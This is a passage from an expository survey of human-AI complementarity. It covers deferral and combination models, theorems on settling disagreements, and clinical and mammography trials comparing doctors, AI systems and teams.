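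A team's average loss is hard to predict from its members' average losses alone. Donahue and colleagues imagine two equally common types of patient and a doctor who takes a weighted average of her own judgement and an algorithm's. In all three of their scenarios, the doctor's average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50.

| Scenario | Losses on type 1 (doctor, algorithm, team) | Losses on type 2 (doctor, algorithm, team) | Team's average loss |
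|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor mostly follows herself on type 1 and the algorithm on type 2 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.65, 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Doctor mostly follows the algorithm on type 1 and herself on type 2 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.65, 0.54 | 0.53 |
| The same, but their strengths differ more | 1.15, 0.20, 0.44 | 0.35, 0.80, 0.46 | 0.45 |

In the top row, the doctor gives more weight to whichever is worse, her own judgement or the algorithm's, and the team does worse than either alone. In the middle row, she gives three-quarters of the weight to whichever is better, but the team still doesn't beat the algorithm. She uses the same weights in the bottom row, where the team beats both only because each member is much better than the other at one type of patient.

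In this model, complementarity can make predictions worse for some patients. The team's loss on each type of patient lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's, so the team can beat the algorithm only on patients with whom the doctor does better. Unless she ignores the algorithm completely for those patients, they get worse predictions than she would have given them alone. In the bottom row, the loss for type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If type 2 were an ethnic minority, the hospital would have improved its average while giving that minority worse predictions.

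### Advice, combination and handing over

Most joint work takes one of three forms, according to Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. The machine can give advice and leave the decision to the person. A formula can combine their two answers, for instance by averaging them. Researchers have found supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications of images with a neural network's. Or a rule can assign each case to either the person or the machine, as when a platform lets a program remove obviously banned posts and sends doubtful ones to a moderator. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) calls the gain from working together on the same case within-instance complementarity, and the gain from dividing the cases across-instance complementarity.

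One way to combine answers, due to Gavin Kerrigan and colleagues, starts from the machine's probability and updates it with the person's answer by Bayes' rule. Suppose the classifier puts the chance of a tumour at 70 per cent. The radiologist's record shows that she reports a tumour in 80 per cent of the scans that contain one and 10 per cent of those that don't. If she reports one now, the combined probability is

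0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.95

This is correct only if her errors are unrelated to the classifier's. If she is looking at the same image, and the classifier has already extracted all the relevant information from it, her answer adds nothing and the probability should stay at 70 per cent, because applying the formula would count the same evidence twice.

Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this when they combined people's labels for photographs with a classifier's. They adjusted the classifier's confidence to make it more or less accurate, and the version with the most accurate confidence never gave the best combined results. In a similar test on skin lesions, they simulated a doctor who knew only the patient's age, the patient's sex and the lesion's location, while the classifier saw only the image. This time, the most accurate confidence did give the best results.

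Handing over whole cases avoids double-counting, because only one party answers each case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, a method in which developers train a machine to answer some cases and pass the rest to a person. Under older methods, a machine handed over a case when it was unsure. Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how good the person is. A system for detecting melanoma may be bad at spotting melanomas that lack pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, the system should answer anyway. If the doctor knows some other condition very well, the system should hand over more of those cases, even when it is fairly confident. Training therefore minimises the sum of the machine's loss on the cases it keeps and the person's loss on the cases it hands over.

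If the only aim is to be right as often as possible, the best rule is to pass case x to the person whenever

P(person is right | x) > P(machine's best answer is right | x)

A person can beat a machine that makes perfect use of its input x only if she knows something more, such as what the patient has told her. But the rule has to assign the case without that extra information. Suppose the classifier reads 80 per cent of a certain kind of scan correctly. The radiologist is right 95 per cent of the time when she has the patient's earlier scans to compare, which she does for half of these patients, and 55 per cent of the time when she doesn't. Her average is 75 per cent, so the rule never gives her a scan of this kind, and accuracy stays at 80 per cent. A rule that took account of whether she had earlier scans would give her the cases where she did, and accuracy would rise to 87.5 per cent.

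More training cannot remove this loss while the rule lacks the information. Nalisnick and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that a rule that could identify exactly where the person was right would have to contain so much of her knowledge that she might have little left to do.

Learning to defer also makes it less clear who is subordinate. The radiologist has the last word on the scans she receives, but the machine chooses which scans to send her. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) presents a version that tracks changes in a person's performance, such as those caused by fatigue, and gives her fewer cases when she seems less reliable. The paper warns that this can reduce human oversight if the machine is wrong, and recommends that experts remain able to override it. When several people and several systems work together, the order in which they consult one another also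 matters, and *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets out to model it.

### Settling disagreements

A person who takes advice has two answers in front of her and must settle on one. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a theorem about yes-or-no questions that requires no assumptions about how she settles disagreements. It does assume a rule called Agreement, which says that when the person and the machine give the same answer, that answer is final. The team then achieves complementarity if and only if two conditions hold:

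- Human Correction: when the final answer follows the person against the machine, the machine is wrong more than half the time.
- Algorithmic Correction: when the final answer follows the machine against the person, the person is wrong more than half the time.

In symbols, let X be the truth, H the person's answer, M the machine's and F the final one. The conditions are

P(M ≠ X | F = H ≠ M) > ½ and P(H ≠ X | F = M ≠ H) > ½

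The team's answers differ from the machine's only where the team followed the person against it, so the team beats the machine exactly when the person is right in more than half of those cases, as with the overrides discussed earlier. By the same reasoning, the team beats the person exactly when the machine is right in more than half of the cases where the team followed it against the person.

In the earlier invented example of overriding, the team does better than either the person or the machine alone. The person overrode the machine in 100 of 1,000 cases and was right in 60 of those, so the team was right in 92 per cent of all cases, compared with 90 per cent for the machine alone. She gave way in the other 200 disagreements. The machine was right in 185 of those and she would have been right in the other 15, so the team gave 170 more correct answers than she would have given alone.

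A team that beats its more accurate member also beats the other. So when the machine is more accurate, as here, only Human Correction needs checking, and when the person is more accurate, only Algorithmic Correction does.

Researchers often aim for appropriate reliance, in which people follow the machine when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues define this as doing each more often than not, and show that it does not guarantee complementarity. Suppose the person in the example accepts the machine's answer in 60 per cent of the 225 disagreements where it is right, and keeps her own in 60 per cent of the 75 where it is wrong. She corrects 45 of the machine's errors but rejects 90 of its correct answers, so the team gets 855 cases right, 45 fewer than the machine alone. The rarer the machine's errors, the more selective she has to be about overruling it. A very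 accurate machine may also discourage people from correcting it at all, which Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap" and suspect in some of the seven clinical studies they examined.

Doctors can have good reasons to break agreement by rejecting an answer that they and the machine both gave. For example, a radiologist and a classifier may both find nothing, but she then looks again because the classifier's confidence was low, and calls the patient back. Under a more general theorem that allows for this, complementarity holds if and only if the net gain from settling disagreements, measured against each member in turn, is larger than the number of right shared answers the team rejects minus the number of wrong ones it rejects. Correcting shared errors can therefore make up for settling some disagreements badly.

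These theorems are exact, but they do not help a radiologist work out which of two conflicting answers about a particular scan is wrong.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

A radiologist working with a machine might simply go with whichever of them is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that in some situations this is less accurate than either party alone, even if both give calibrated probabilities. A radiologist's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the patients to whom she gives an 80 per cent chance of a tumour have one. The same result holds for any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party. Knowing each party's overall accuracy is not enough either, since it contains even less information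 than a probability for every case.

An invented example follows the structure of their proof. Of 17 patients, 14 have tumours and 3 are healthy. The radiologist cannot tell the healthy patients from 2 of those with tumours, so she gives all five a 40 per cent chance of having a tumour, and she is certain about the other 12. The classifier cannot separate the healthy patients from those 12, so it gives all fifteen an 80 per cent chance and the other 2 a 100 per cent chance. Both are perfectly calibrated. If any probability above 50 per cent counts as a tumour diagnosis, the radiologist misses 2 tumours and the classifier misdiagnoses the 3 healthy patients. Averaging the two probabilities gives the healthy patients a 60 per cent chance, and following the more confident party gives them 80 per cent, so the team makes 3 mistakes under either rule. With another 17 patients and the roles reversed,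 each party alone makes 5 mistakes in 34 cases, and the team makes 6.

Records of the two parties' answers side by side would have prevented this. They would show that the patient is healthy whenever one party says 40 per cent and the other 80, and a rule based on them would get all 34 patients right. When learning to defer succeeds, it does so by training on data of this kind. Independent errors also help. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a majority of jurors is more accurate than any single juror if they judge independently and each is right more often than not. But a hospital cannot make a radiologist's errors independent of a classifier's when both look at the same image.

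The theorem leaves one gap for cases where a party is certain, since following that party is safe if its certainties are always correct. So the radiologist could let the classifier decide except when she is certain that it is wrong, which is how Meehl's sociologist treats the professor in the hip cast. Being 95 per cent sure isn't enough, because she may be right much less often than that when the classifier disagrees with her.

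Peng and colleagues prove that every such rule fails in some possible setting, but a rule may still work in most hospitals. Their result also concerns the accuracy of yes-or-no answers. If predictions are instead scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, the average of the person's and the machine's probabilities never scores worse than the less accurate of the two.

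### New information and the cost of misusing it

When a machine gives advice, the result also depends on how well the person uses it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that for squared error and similar losses

reduction in the person's loss = value of the machine's new information − cost of misusing it

The value of the new information is how much a perfect reasoner who knew everything the person knows would reduce their loss by also seeing the machine's output. The harm from misuse depends on how far the person's conclusion is from the one that reasoner would reach. If the harm is greater than the value, the person does worse with the advice than without it.

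New information can be worth much more when combined with other evidence than on its own. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and a machine each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. In a population of a million, each flags 700 of the 1,000 people who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy. A single flag from either therefore means a 6.5 per cent chance of being ill, which is too low to justify a risky treatment. But if their errors are independent, 490 of the ill people and about 100 of the healthy ones are flagged by both, so someone with two flags has an 83.1 per cent chance of being ill.

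If the doctor and the machine both rely on the same blood test and flag exactly the same people, the second flag leaves the chance of illness at 6.5 per cent. Suppose instead that only a tenth of each party's false alarms come from a harmless condition that misleads both. About 1,080 healthy people then get two flags, and the chance that someone flagged twice is ill is 31 per cent, compared with 83 per cent if the false alarms were independent. A doctor who still believes 83 per cent is showing *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence.

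Amin and colleagues measure the sharing by *informational overlap*, the share of the machine's information that the person already has. Their model contains a large pool of equally good clues about some quantity, such as the size of a tumour. The person and the machine each see some of the clues and take their average. If the machine has used 100 clues and the person has already seen 60 of them, the overlap λ is 0.6. More clues make an estimate more precise, and precision here is one divided by the variance of the errors. Let t₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, t_H that of the person's clues and t_M that of the machine's, and let T be the sum of all three. A person who combines the two estimates as if they had no clues in common has an expected squared error of

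1/T + 2λt_M/T²

The first part is the error she would have if the estimates really were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Her expected error alone is 1/(t₀ + t_H), and the machine's is 1/(t₀ + t_M).

These formulas produce three patterns as the machine improves. The table assumes that t₀ and t_H both equal 1, so a machine with a precision of 1 is exactly as good as the person.

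| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.25) | Never | Machine's precision below 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| Intermediate (0.6) | Below 0.4 | Between 0.4 and 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| High (0.9) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, advice helps however weak the machine is, because most of what it contributes is new. Complementarity lasts until the machine is so good that the person's double-counting does more harm than her clues do good. With intermediate overlap, a weak machine makes her worse, because she mostly hears her own evidence again and takes it for confirmation. The hospital should withhold the advice until the machine has improved. With high overlap, there is no stage at which the two should work together. At an overlap of 0.9 and a precision of 1, the person and the machine would each have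 an expected error of 0.50 alone, but with advice hers is 0.53. High overlap begins at

½ + t_H / 2(t₀ + t_H)

which is 0.75 here.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if machines keep improving and people keep misusing them in the same way. The second condition matters because a person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the machine alone. Even if people do keep misusing machines, the conclusion seems too strong for their own model, in which a machine has access to only some of the clues and stops improving once it has used those. If a doctor learns most of what matters by talking to patients and examining them, the machine may use every clue it has and still do worse than the doctor and machine together.

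The overlap could rise if a hospital gave the machine access to the doctor's notes, or fall if the doctor used the time the machine saved her to ask patients about things that are not in their files, although the model treats it as fixed for a given field. The thresholds would also be different for people who make some other mistake, such as giving the machine's advice too little weight.

Amin and colleagues recommend training machines to predict what people miss. A machine may score higher on a standard test because it has become better at detecting what doctors already see, which does little to help a doctor who uses it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to measure how much of the information in each party's decisions the other doesn't use. People would also misuse advice less if they were told what evidence it was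 based on. A radiologist who knows that a score is based on a shadow she has already seen is less likely to count the shadow twice.

### Is beating both the right goal?

Ferrario and colleagues raise four objections to judging human-AI teams mainly by whether they achieve complementarity. One is that complementarity has little theory behind it. Researchers usually explain it by saying that people and machines have different information and abilities, which is true but leaves open how a person should reconcile two conflicting answers. The theorems about correction and overlap partly answer this objection, but they describe what a good reconciliation achieves more than how to reach one.

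People also cannot establish complementarity until they know the correct answer, so a radiologist cannot use it to choose between her own answer and the classifier's. Measuring it takes more work than measuring accuracy, because the hospital has to record what the radiologist and the classifier would each have said alone. Researchers know little about whether it lasts after the developer updates the system or as users learn.

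The remaining objections are about what the definition leaves out. It compares the team only with its members, so a pair that gets 45 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong achieves complementarity if its members get 48 and 50 wrong alone. It leaves out accountability and fairness, including the harm to one group of patients in Donahue and colleagues' model. It also leaves out the size of the gain and the effort it takes. Reading one more scan in 10,000 correctly counts as complementarity just as much as reading one more in ten correctly, even if the radiologist has to spend twice as long on every scan. Ferrario and colleagues would prefer researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity", in which the gain is worth the effort.

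They propose to keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable. This extends computational reliabilism from the machine to the pair. On this view, a patient is justified in accepting a joint diagnosis if the radiologist and the classifier, working together in a fixed way, form a reliable process. A record of outperforming both members is evidence of reliability, along with results for subgroups, staff training and monitoring. A team can be reliable without such a record, because a doctor who always deferred to a perfect machine would be perfectly reliable but could not outperform it. A team can also outperform both members without being reliable, as the pair with 45 errors shows.

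Demoting complementarity in this way is sensible, but it may still overrate its value to the patient. If the team is right 92 per cent of the time, she has the same reason to believe its diagnosis whether the classifier alone would have been right 90 per cent of the time or 94. Ferrario and colleagues value complementarity because it indicates that either party alone would have been less reliable. That comparison is more useful to the hospital, which has to decide whether to keep the radiologist, the classifier or both.

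## What have trials of people working with AI found?

A team of a person and an AI beats both of its members if it settles their disagreements well enough, but how often real people manage this is an empirical question. Researchers have tested it in well over a hundred experiments, many of which didn't compare the team with the AI alone. A hospital may learn from such an experiment that its radiologists read scans better with a classifier than without one, but not whether the classifier would have done better alone.

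### A hundred experiments, mostly on decisions

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together. On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

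These averages cover very different results. The table shows how teams compared with their better member in different groups of experiments, in standard deviations.

| Experiments | Average difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People created something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
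| People were better alone than the machine | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The machine was better alone than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 of the 370 measured effects and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks is probably not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each answered the whole question. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

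Whether the person or the machine was better alone made a bigger difference. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with a machine's help, which was below the 73 per cent the machine scored alone. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the help of a machine that was also right 73 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

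That may be so, but a simpler explanation is that people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and somebody who mostly keeps her own answers will end up fairly close to her own accuracy. If she is more accurate than the machine, a little good advice makes the team better than either alone, but if she is less accurate, she first has to make up the whole gap. Advice helped people more with the hotel reviews, where they gained 14 points, than with the birds, where they gained 9, but only the people classifying birds achieved complementarity with the AI.

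The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported them. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. When people saw the machine's explanations but got no feedback, teams performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, teams performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though with a wide margin of error. No study had deliberately varied feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. It is plausible, however, that explanations help people only once they can learn which kinds of explanation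 go with wrong answers.

Later reviews of medical studies are no more encouraging about complementarity. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. They found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians gained more when they considered the case and the AI's output together than when they considered them one after the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, adds that researchers defined success inconsistently and mostly measured short-term task performance, so even the benefits they found may not have reached patients.

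### Radiologists who misused good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps explain why good advice can fail to improve people's judgements. The researchers had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with a classifier's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists. They also tested the classifier alone.

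The classifier was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its output with a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate still. Yet showing radiologists the classifier's predictions did not improve their average accuracy, although it moved their probability estimates about 18 per cent closer to the classifier's. They also took slightly longer over each patient. Access to clinical history, which the classifier didn't have, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

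On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists improved when the classifier gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves, and got worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the pattern of reasoning that best fitted these answers and found two mistakes. Radiologists gave the classifier too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated its output as independent of that reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake, called correlation neglect, caused the loss of accuracy, because giving good advice too little weight makes it less useful but cannot by itself make anyone less accurate.

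In an invented example, one patient in five has some condition, and a radiologist who has studied the X-ray puts this patient's chance at 10 per cent. The classifier puts it at 40 per cent. If she treats that as new evidence, it multiplies her odds by about 2.7 and raises her estimate to 23 per cent. Even if she gives it only a quarter of that weight, her estimate rises to between 12 and 13 per cent. But the classifier's figure may be based on a faint shadow that she has already examined and dismissed, in which case she should not have raised her estimate at all. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the classifier gave middling probabilities, whereas someone who combined the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

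The researchers had told the radiologists that the classifier used only the X-ray, shown them fifty examples and tested their understanding of the instructions. So telling people in general terms what evidence a system uses does not seem to stop them from counting that evidence twice. Telling them which part of the image produced a particular score might help more, but the experiment didn't test that.

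Agarwal and colleagues also used their data to calculate how a hospital should have divided the cases. Because the radiologists used the advice poorly, the best policy gave most cases to the classifier alone or to an unassisted radiologist, and few to a radiologist with the classifier's help. The classifier alone did better than assisted radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent, but worse than people when it was unsure. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, a radiologist's time is hardly ever worth paying for, but if it costs enough, people should take part in about half of the cases.

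### Seven clinical studies, answer by answer

Explaining why a team fails requires a record of what happened in each disagreement. Campagner and colleagues assembled such records from seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered alone, saw a system's answer, and then gave a final one. All seven allow a comparison with the system alone. In five, however, researchers simulated the system, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real classifier. The last two columns of the table count the cases in which clinicians kept their own answer when the system disagreed.

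| Task | System | Clinicians alone | System alone | Together | Kept a right answer against a wrong system | Kept a wrong answer against a right system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heartbeat traces | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding in the gut | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
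| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal fractures | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The teams achieved complementarity in the last three studies, where the clinicians were more accurate than the system, but not in the other four, where the system was more accurate. This matches the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found. The spinal study weakens the match, because its clinicians gave only 3 more correct answers than the system out of 288.

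In the knee MRI study, radiologists working with the system got 1,196 answers right, compared with 1,181 for unaided radiologists and 1,242 for the system alone. Most of the team's shortfall against the system came from the 440 times the radiologists kept their own answer when the system disagreed. They were right in 202 of those cases (46 per cent) and wrong in 238, so they got 36 fewer answers right than if they had followed the system. A team needs to be right in more than half of such cases to beat the system. The radiologists lost another 10 correct answers by changing answers on which they and the system had agreed, because they abandoned 11 right ones and corrected only 1 wrong one.

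Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to the dominance trap, but their counts suggest that the main problem was clinicians keeping wrong answers, rather than giving up correct ones. In these four studies, clinicians kept their own answer in 85 to 91 per cent of the cases in which they were right and the system was wrong, but also in 59 to 84 per cent of the cases in which they were wrong and the system was right.

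Stubbornness does less harm to people who are right in most of their disagreements with the system. The clinicians assessing ulcerative colitis were as stubborn as those looking for inflammation of the small bowel. Each group was wrong when the system was right a little over 500 times, and kept the wrong answer in about two-thirds of those cases. But the colitis clinicians were right when the system was wrong 635 times, compared with 397 times for the small-bowel clinicians, so their stubbornness also preserved many more correct answers.

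Some of the gains may come from looking at a case twice rather than from the advice. In the colorectal study, clinicians corrected 245 answers that they and the system had both got wrong, and changed 173 that both had got right to wrong ones. The system's agreement gave them no obvious reason to change their answers, so they may have noticed more when they watched the video again. Adding a group that looked twice without advice would show how much of the improvement comes from the second look.

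### Changing who reads which scan

In all these studies, people received advice on every case and then decided. A hospital can also use a system to decide how much human attention each case gets. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested this in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. They randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

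| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. That analysis also found that the workload of reading scans fell by 44 per cent. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. They are the trial's closest measure of dangerous misses. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more in these cancers and narrowly succeeded, because the results are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise.

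This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test because it comes from ordinary screening and includes what happened to the women afterwards. But detection improved much more than the outcomes patients care about most. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused any harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so its results don't show how many belong to each group.

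The trial also had no group whose mammograms the system read alone. It shows that a redesigned partnership can match or outperform two radiologists while taking much less time, but it doesn't establish complementarity. It can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking them, either.

Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the AI system alone. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. The researchers judged both no worse than two radiologists. One radiologist plus AI seems to have had a small advantage over AI alone, but these figures leave out false alarms, and two readers who can each flag a scan will naturally find more cancers than one reader.

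For some tasks, a machine-alone group makes no sense. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software pointed out possible growths to doctors during colonoscopy. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The software cannot steer the instrument or remove growths, so the only useful comparison is with doctors who don't have it. Vaccaro and colleagues required results for the human alone and the AI alone, so their analysis left out such tasks and may have missed some of the most successful partnerships.

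### Language models as advisers

Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot can discuss a whole case with a doctor, including the patient's history. In an early randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on their diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

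More recent experiments have found larger benefits. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8 per cent alone to 82.6 per cent with a language model. When they changed their minds, it helped nearly five times as often as it hurt. This comparison doesn't show whether physicians using the model did better than the model would have done alone.

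The same experiment shows that the way advice is presented can easily influence people. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice 35 per cent of the time with a citation, compared with 92 per cent without one. Citations seem to have made physicians more willing to agree whether or not the advice was correct. If these rates held generally, citations would improve the final answers only when the model was right in more than 57 per cent of its disagreements with physicians. A very good model would exceed that threshold, but its citations would still make physicians more likely to accept its wrong answers.

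Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) included a comparison with AI alone in *First, do NOHARM*, which they have since updated with newer models. They took 100 real cases in which general physicians had asked specialists for advice, and recruited specialists to rate thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Then 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher for recommending the right actions and leaving out the wrong ones, and errors that could do more harm counted for more.

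Physicians with AI did better than physicians without it, but worse than the leading models alone. Some physicians with access to the model did not use it. The others exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and often left out valuable actions it had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had included those actions, the combined plans would have outperformed both the physicians and the model.

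This shows that each side had something the other lacked, which complementarity requires, but not that the physicians could have achieved complementarity. The researchers knew which suggestions were valuable because specialists had rated them, whereas the physicians had to pick them out themselves. Applied to the knee study, the same method would overstate what the radiologists could have achieved, because it would assume that they accepted only the system's correct answers.

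The evidence on language models in medicine is also limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that met its standards. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way, and their combined result was compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. In two others, overall scores for diagnosis and treatment rose by about 5 percentage points with a model's help. In studies that also tested the model alone, people working with it did not always do better than the model.

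### What happens as the systems improve?

If the pattern in these experiments continues, complementarity will become rarer as machines improve. A system that improves at a task while doctors stay the same will eventually overtake them, and teams have tended to do worse than the machine alone once it is better than the people. The comparison between GPT-4 and the doctors who used it already fits this pattern, as does the later one with GPT-5.4.

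Working with AI may still improve people's performance. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people gained more over their unaided performance when the AI was better than they were. A hospital that compares its doctors' results only with their own earlier results could therefore see improvement every year and never notice that the AI would have done better without the doctors.

More accurate machines also leave less room for improvement. A team can outperform a machine by at most the machine's error rate, which is 20 percentage points if the machine is right 80 per cent of the time and 2 points if it is right 98 per cent of the time. Smaller gains are also harder to detect. A trial needs about 200 independent cases in each group to distinguish 80 per cent accuracy from 90 per cent, and about 2,300 to distinguish 98 per cent from 99 per cent. The trial by Wu and colleagues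 collected 606 responses in total.

These comparisons come mostly from different studies of different tasks, so they don't establish a general rule. The machine was often better in studies where people had little time, no practice and no access to the patient. Doctors who can examine a patient have information that no written case contains. Practice might also help. Berger and colleagues found three experiments with records detailed enough to follow people from case to case, and participants learned to side with a better-performing system when they had useful signals to learn from. But learning to follow a better system only brings a team up to that system's level. To do better than the system, people also have to learn where it fails, and they see fewer failures as it improves.

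People may also have to compete with other AI systems to correct a model's errors. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models gave better recommendations when several AI systems worked together. A human reviewer is then worth adding only if she catches errors that a second system misses, which is harder than catching the first system's errors. She may be able to do so where the systems miss the same kinds of error.

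People's use of a system can change considerably after it is deployed. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital group introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the software reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The study compares radiologists before and during the rollout and has no group of scans that the software read alone. The rejection rate may have fallen because the radiologists learned that the software was usually right, or because they became less inclined to check it.

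## How do machine-learned systems depend on people?

People and machine-learned systems depend on each other, since the systems also need what people know. For example, when a radiologist rejects the software's report of a blood clot, she produces a correction that the developers could learn from. If she stops checking the reports, she no longer produces these corrections.

Language models are trained on text, most of which people originally wrote for each other. Models learned much of their programming from Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, point out that the last models whose developers disclosed their training data relied heavily on that site and its sister sites. Classifiers need labels, and chatbots need people to judge their answers. Developers also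 need test questions to which somebody knows the answers, and information about what has changed since training.

### Labels carry the experts' errors

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing the radiology department of a large American hospital. Its managers, many of them practising radiologists, were deciding whether to adopt five diagnostic tools. One estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, one outlined brain tumours, one sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and two looked for breast cancer. The tools' developers had reported impressive results, such as a score of 0.989 for the bone-age tool on a scale where 1 is perfect. But all five disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them, and the tumour tool included half the scalp in its outline.

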